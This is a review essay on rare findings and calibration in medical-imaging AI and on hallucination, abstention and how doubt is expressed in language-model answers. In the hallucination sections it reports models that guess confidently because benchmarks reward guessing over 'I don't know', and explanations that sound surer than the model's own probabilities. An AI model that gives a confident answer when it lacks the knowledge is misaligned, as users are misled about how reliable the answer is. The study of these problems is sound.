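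The experiment made such ties common. Radiologists only had to rate a specific condition if they had given its broader category a probability above 10%, and conditions they didn't rate apparently counted as zero. The researchers warn that some conclusions change if they measure distance from the panel's probability instead of concordance. They prefer concordance because the distance is small for any rare finding, even if someone answers 0% every time.

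Despite its advantage, CheXzero only ranks patients and doesn't give hospitals a probability to display. Turning the ranking into probabilities requires positive cases, which the study lacked for more than half of the findings.

### Newer models and a working hospital

These models are now several years old. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a recent competition for models that read chest X-rays. Teams trained their models on 142,928 images from a Spanish hospital. One task covered 30 known findings, and the other covered six rarer ones without training labels, such as goitre and scoliosis. Models that learn from images and text together improved results on both tasks, but rare findings remained difficult when images came from different hospitals.

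The second hospital's test set for the six unlabelled findings had only 79 images. Two radiologists initially disagreed about 49 of them, and a third settled whether a finding was present. Specialists often disagree about what a rare finding looks like, so errors in their answers may limit how well anyone can test a model. All 79 images also contained at least one of the six findings. Calibration measured on these images wouldn't carry over to ordinary patients, because the findings are much rarer among them.

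The competition ranked teams by how well their models ordered the images for each finding, averaged over findings. It also reported expected calibration error, but that did not affect the ranking, so a team could win with poorly calibrated probabilities. The competition tested the models without doctors, so its results don't show what doctors would do with an uncertain answer.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied how radiologists used AI in daily practice to diagnose a more familiar condition, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). They followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects it. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. At first they rejected 30% of the positive results, but by the second year only 12%.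 Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them.

The change suggests that the low weight radiologists gave the model in the first experiment, when they were new to it, might rise with use. It is harder to tell whether they became more accurate. When radiologists had overridden the AI to diagnose an embolism, they and the AI agreed that there was none on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The AI may have been right, but treatment may also have cleared some of the clots. A radiologist who sees a rare disease once every few years won't get enough feedback to learn how much to trust the model on it.

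### Whether to show a poorly tested probability

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 324 patients, four of whom have a rare disease. The model flags three of the four and 5% of the patients without the disease. The 95% interval for the share of ill patients it detects runs from about 30% to 95%. A radiologist puts a new patient's chance of having the disease at 30%, based on the clinical history. For simplicity, the history is independent of what the model detects in the image.

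| | If the model detects 30% of ill patients | If it detects 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease after a flag | 72% | 89% |
| Chance of disease without a flag | 24% | 2% |

A flag should make the radiologist more suspicious in either case, so it is still somewhat useful despite the poor test. But the absence of a flag might almost rule out the disease or mean very little, and the hospital can't tell which from four patients. If the display gives this patient a 1% chance of having the disease, the radiologist could drop a correct suspicion. Hospitals could reasonably show flags and hide low probabilities for diseases like this.

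The flag should probably not come with a percentage. The test can't support a figure such as 34%, and the experiment gives some reason to think middling probabilities do harm even for much better tested findings. A note that the model flagged three of four known cases would at least show how little evidence there is. None of the experiments described here tested a display like this.

False alarms limit how many diseases a system can handle this way. If it checked for 79 findings and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy patients for each, the average patient would get about four false flags. Cutting the rate to 0.5% would reduce that to about 0.4, but the model would miss more patients who are ill.

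A radiologist may also draw conclusions from a hidden probability. If the system hides only uncertain results, she can infer from a blank space that the result was uncertain. If it hides results for diseases on which nobody has tested it properly, she may take the blank as an all-clear. Agarwal and colleagues quizzed participants on whether a missing prediction meant that the disease was absent according to the model, so they were evidently aware of this risk. For untested diseases, printing "Not tested for this disease" would be safer than leaving a blank.

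## Language models, rare facts and expressed doubt

A radiology display has a place for a percentage, but a chatbot usually answers a question about an obscure fact with a sentence. If someone asks for the birthday of a little-known mathematician, the chatbot may give a date in the same words whether that date appeared in its training text a thousand times or never. The chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program trained on a large amount of text to assign a probability to each possible next word. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from such a model a *hallucination*.

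Rare facts resemble the tail classes of an image collection, but they are harder to learn from related examples. A classifier with five photographs of an orchid species can use what it learned from photographs of other orchids, while a language model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's.

### Counting the facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well must get some rare facts wrong when it generates text, and how to estimate the share it gets wrong.

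Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. So about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and the 20% is the *singleton rate*.

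A model that predicts text well has to allow for those statements, so it gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays of people it hasn't seen. It can't know the dates, so it does best by spreading that probability evenly over 365 days. When the same model generates birthday statements, about 20% of them concern unseen people, and 364 out of 365 of those are wrong, so the error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

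The number of people mentioned once indicates how much is missing from the training text. The model won't necessarily get those people's birthdays wrong, since it could memorise all 20 million.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

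Here, s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. With the numbers above and δ = 0, the bound is 18.0%. It falls to 7.7% if N is one million. At 100,000 it is below zero and guarantees nothing, so the theorem is informative only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to the bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example.

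Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. The test for the easier task uses a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/m. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice the test's error rate. In the example, the model gives each date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects all of them, including the true ones. Those true statements make up 20% of the true half, or 10% of the whole mixture, so the model's error rate is at least 20%, apart from the same corrections.

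The same comparison covers errors unrelated to rarity. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and found the one D, so correcting the error wouldn't have required more text about the word.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem treats each fact as arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the data helps predict it. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that appear several times. The title of a published article, for instance, usually appears on the authors' web pages and in several indexes. Invented references were still a notorious problem when Kalai and Vempala wrote, so these errors must have another cause, such as a model too small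 to store every title.

In real models, the relationship seems more gradual. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more of them. A real model can therefore fail on a fact that appears a few times in its training data, which the singleton argument doesn't predict.

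The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Someone who asks only about famous people will see fewer errors. If half of the birthdays a genealogist asks about are missing from the text, a model that always answers will get about half of them wrong.

Collecting more text doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows, because new text also mentions new obscure people.

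The other simplifications mostly make the theorem optimistic. It assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that the training text contains no errors, whereas real text contains mistakes that the model can reproduce.

An assistant that searches the web or a database can find facts the model never learned, and Kalai and Vempala regard their result as a reason to give it that ability. Searching helps less when no page states the fact, or when a page mixes up details of two people with the same name. The singleton rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current assistant is wrong, but it explains why training on text alone leaves this kind of error.

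### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, and the theorem accounts for this through the term δ. δ is the difference between how often the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m occur, together, in the model's output and how often they occur in the training source.

In the birthday example, confident answers make up 80% of both the original model's output and the source, so δ is zero. If the model instead says "I don't know" about every unseen person, it gives that reply a probability of 1, so the reply counts as a confident answer. Confident answers then make up 100% of the model's output but still only 80% of the source. δ rises to 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate of 0.2, and the theorem no longer requires any errors.

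In this theorem, "calibrated" means that the model's output resembles the text it learned from. People seldom write down that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a chatbot that abstained on every unseen birthday and attached an accurate percentage to every other answer would still be miscalibrated in this sense. For the user, it would be better calibrated than a chatbot that guesses.

Developers train models further after the initial training on text, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that this *post-training* often fails to stop models from guessing because the tests developers compete on reward guesses. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't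 know" and one gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points and the model should abstain unless it is more than 80% sure, as under Chow's rule when declining costs a fifth as much as an error. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

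Developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know" during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, the paper highlights its results on mathematics problems, and recognising that one can't solve a problem may differ from recognising that one never learned a date.

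### Does the model have any sign that it is guessing?

A reader may believe a model's wrong answer for any of three reasons. The model may have no usable signal of its own uncertainty, it may have one that its wording doesn't convey, or the wording may convey the doubt and the reader may misuse it. Each problem needs a different remedy, and better wording doesn't help if the model has no usable signal.

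In the idealised birthday example, the model's probabilities perfectly distinguish birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. It assigns nearly 100% probability to the right date for a person it has learned about, and about 0.3% to every date for an unseen person. The error arises because it still picks a date for the unseen person and states it the same way as a date it has learned.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would know not to trust them, but a user who asked only once wouldn't see that they conflict.

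A model's confidence is not always a useful signal. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were deliberately hard for both people and AI. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with their confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. When the humans and an agent disagreed, choosing between them based on the agent's confidence worked little better than chance.

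Part of the reason may be that disagreements include few easy questions, because humans and agents usually agree on those. A confidence score can look useful overall just by separating easy questions from hard ones, but a team needs it most for the disagreements. In one example, an agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87%.

How researchers obtain a model's uncertainty also affects how well calibrated it is. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to select it from 24. The model gave its own moves an average probability of 97%, but only 53% were right. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the expected calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15.

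Even this better signal failed in one case. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The models' stated uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague, but it hardly changed when other pieces resembled the right one, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. A question about an obscure person with a famous namesake might cause the same problem, though the experiment didn't test such questions.

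Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A developer who uses post-training to reduce false statements may need to recalibrate the model's probabilities before showing them to anyone.

### What readers can tell from an ordinary answer

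*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's signal about its own uncertainty reaches the reader. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. All three models are now old, but the method would work with any model whose probabilities researchers can access.

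For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. For trivia, they showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". They chose questions from across the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

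| Questions and model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a fairly good signal of whether their answers were right, but readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at judging the multiple-choice answers.

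Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its probabilities indicate. One is that post-training often uses people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has stated an answer, the most likely continuation is an argument for that answer. This experiment doesn't directly support either reason.

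In a second experiment, each explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", and was long, short, or a single sentence stating the answer and the confidence. Readers trusted explanations much more when the phrases expressed more confidence. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than single sentences, but the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences.

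Both figures are low because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" was as likely to introduce a guess as a well-supported answer. When they kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations.

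That is a simulation, since no participant saw matched phrases throughout. Someone who did might learn to rely on them more, or might start to ignore "I am not sure" after seeing it often. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get good results, although they found that the exact values mattered little.

Matched phrases didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment, recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people who had no better answer to give.

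A user who can look things up is better off. Suppose a chatbot gives her 100 answers, and 60 are right. As before, a wrong answer costs 100, and a check that always finds the truth costs 20. Accepting everything costs 4,000 and checking everything costs 2,000. If the wording marks 50 answers as sure, and 42 of them are right, she can accept those 50 and check the rest, for a total of 800 + 1,000 = 1,800. That wording has an AUC of 0.75, like the models in the experiment.

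With an AUC of 0.60, like that of the readers, she might feel surer about 50 answers, of which 35 are right. That is 70%, below her threshold of 80%, so she should still check every answer, and the wording saves her no checking. With an AUC of 0.75, it saves her a modest amount.

### Putting doubt into words

Phrases are the most natural way for a chatbot to express doubt, but they don't correspond neatly to probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

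| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

In the study, people relied on an answer less than 10% of the time for nearly all expressions of doubt, and more than 80% of the time for most expressions of confidence. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore has few phrases that would lead people to rely on its answer about that often. The differences between phrases in the middle of the range are also unreliable. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, too few to be confident that "fairly sure" leads people to rely on an answer more than "pretty sure" does.

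"I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt in the chatbot output the study collected. If readers react to it as strongly in practice, they will treat a hedged guess almost as if the model had declined to answer. The guess can still be useful, because a name or date gives them something to search for.

A milder hedge may have the opposite effect. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's view, but made fewer of them switch sides. People sometimes moved away from the AI's view, often because they had misread it, and this happened more when the AI expressed low confidence. Depending on its strength, a hedge can evidently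 make a response more persuasive or harder to understand.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on whether hedges improve decisions. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, with or without responses from a fictional search engine based on a language model. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. People's own answers also became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

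Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A direct comparison would be needed to show that first-person wording is better, because two equally effective phrases can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant one. Poelitz and colleagues say the experiment found no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report one.

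Poelitz and colleagues' experiment shows how much the placement of hedges matters. They showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle game and asked whether the AI had selected the right piece. With the AI's usual brief messages, people accepted 78% of wrong selections and couldn't distinguish them from right ones (an AUC of 0.50). When the messages described the selected piece precisely and added a hedge to wrong selections, people accepted 36% of the wrong selections but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

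The researchers placed those hedges using the true answers, which a working system doesn't have. In another condition, they placed hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high. That signal had an AUC of about 0.55 for detecting errors, and the hedges could then do more harm than good. People deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The wording was the same in both conditions, so the problem was the model's signal.

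Models also hedge less than their signals would justify. In the recorded puzzle games and replays, they asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, depending on the model, and acted without asking on most of the turns where they were least certain. A developer could make models hedge more with different instructions or training, but this would help only if they hedged mainly when they were wrong.

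Readers can misuse good information too. Teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments seldom misused the agents' help overall. They missed correct help in 3.9% of cases and gave up a right answer on an agent's advice in 1.7%. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong first answer, teams missed correct help 64.5% of the time, and the most skilled teams were particularly susceptible to this. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer, so giving checkable reasons may work better than adding another confidence score.

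### Marking doubtful words and steps

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and a single hedge doesn't show which one is doubtful. A biography might name the right university but give the wrong birthday. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help. The 192 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. They could all follow links in the answer or search the web.

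The 48 people in each of the four groups saw the same answers with different displays:

- One group saw no uncertainty.
- Another saw a bar with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer.
- A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty.
- The last saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades where the model had given the word a lower probability.

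| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shaded words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only significant change in agreement. Because half of the AI's answers were right and there were only two possible answers, accuracy depends only on the difference between the two agreement rates:

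accuracy = ½ + ½ × (agreement when right − agreement when wrong)

With shaded words, agreement rose by 5.9 points when the AI was right and by 5.6 points when it was wrong. These increases were nearly equal, so people accepted more answers without getting better at spotting errors. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

Villavicencio and colleagues think shading some words in an answer reassures people. Most words are left unshaded, and a reader may take them as confirmed. Some participants found that the shading helped them see what to check, while others called it visual noise.

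The shading is also a poor guide to factual errors. A model may give a word a low probability because there are several good ways to continue the sentence, even when the fact is correct. Kalai and Vempala raise the same objection to using word probabilities as a measure of confidence in facts.

The experiment's calculation could also understate the model's uncertainty. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. When a word had several tokens, the researchers averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. If a surname has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole surname is 0.36, so the uncertainty is 64%. The averaging gives √0.36 = 0.6, so the display shows an uncertainty of 40%.

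The diagram of reasoning steps made people check answers less but did not affect how often they agreed with them. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those who were shown no uncertainty, and they clicked fewer links. The researchers warn that people may rely on such a display instead of checking outside sources.

The searches that people skipped seem to have been mostly unnecessary, though. With the diagram, people searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The second rate is close to the overall rate without any display, and people didn't agree with wrong answers more often. In this experiment, the diagram may therefore have saved people some effort with little harm. The link results are harder to interpret because the paper gives search rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which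 can't average to the overall rate it reports, 31.8%.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences. The diagram arranged arguments for and against the answer more clearly than ordinary text does, so people might have searched less even without the percentages. The displays also used different estimates of uncertainty. The model stated its own uncertainty for whole answers and reasoning steps, while the shading came from word probabilities. The researchers didn't select answers for the accuracy of these estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems would show.

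The lack of any gain in accuracy could come from a weak signal or from people's failure to use a good one, and it is hard to tell which without a measure of how well each signal distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Reporting the AUC of both the estimates and people's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

Checking may have been unreliable. The researchers chose questions that most people and popular search engines can't easily answer, and one participant who reported checking carefully was right only half the time. Such failures are likely to be common for obscure facts. Under the earlier assumptions, if a user still gets the answer wrong 30% of the time after searching, her threshold for accepting an answer falls from 80% to 50%. She would then accept one with a 60% chance of being right, unless she can leave the question open. She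 usually can for an obscure birthday, and a chatbot that answers "I don't know" makes that choice easier than one that gives a date with a few words shaded red.
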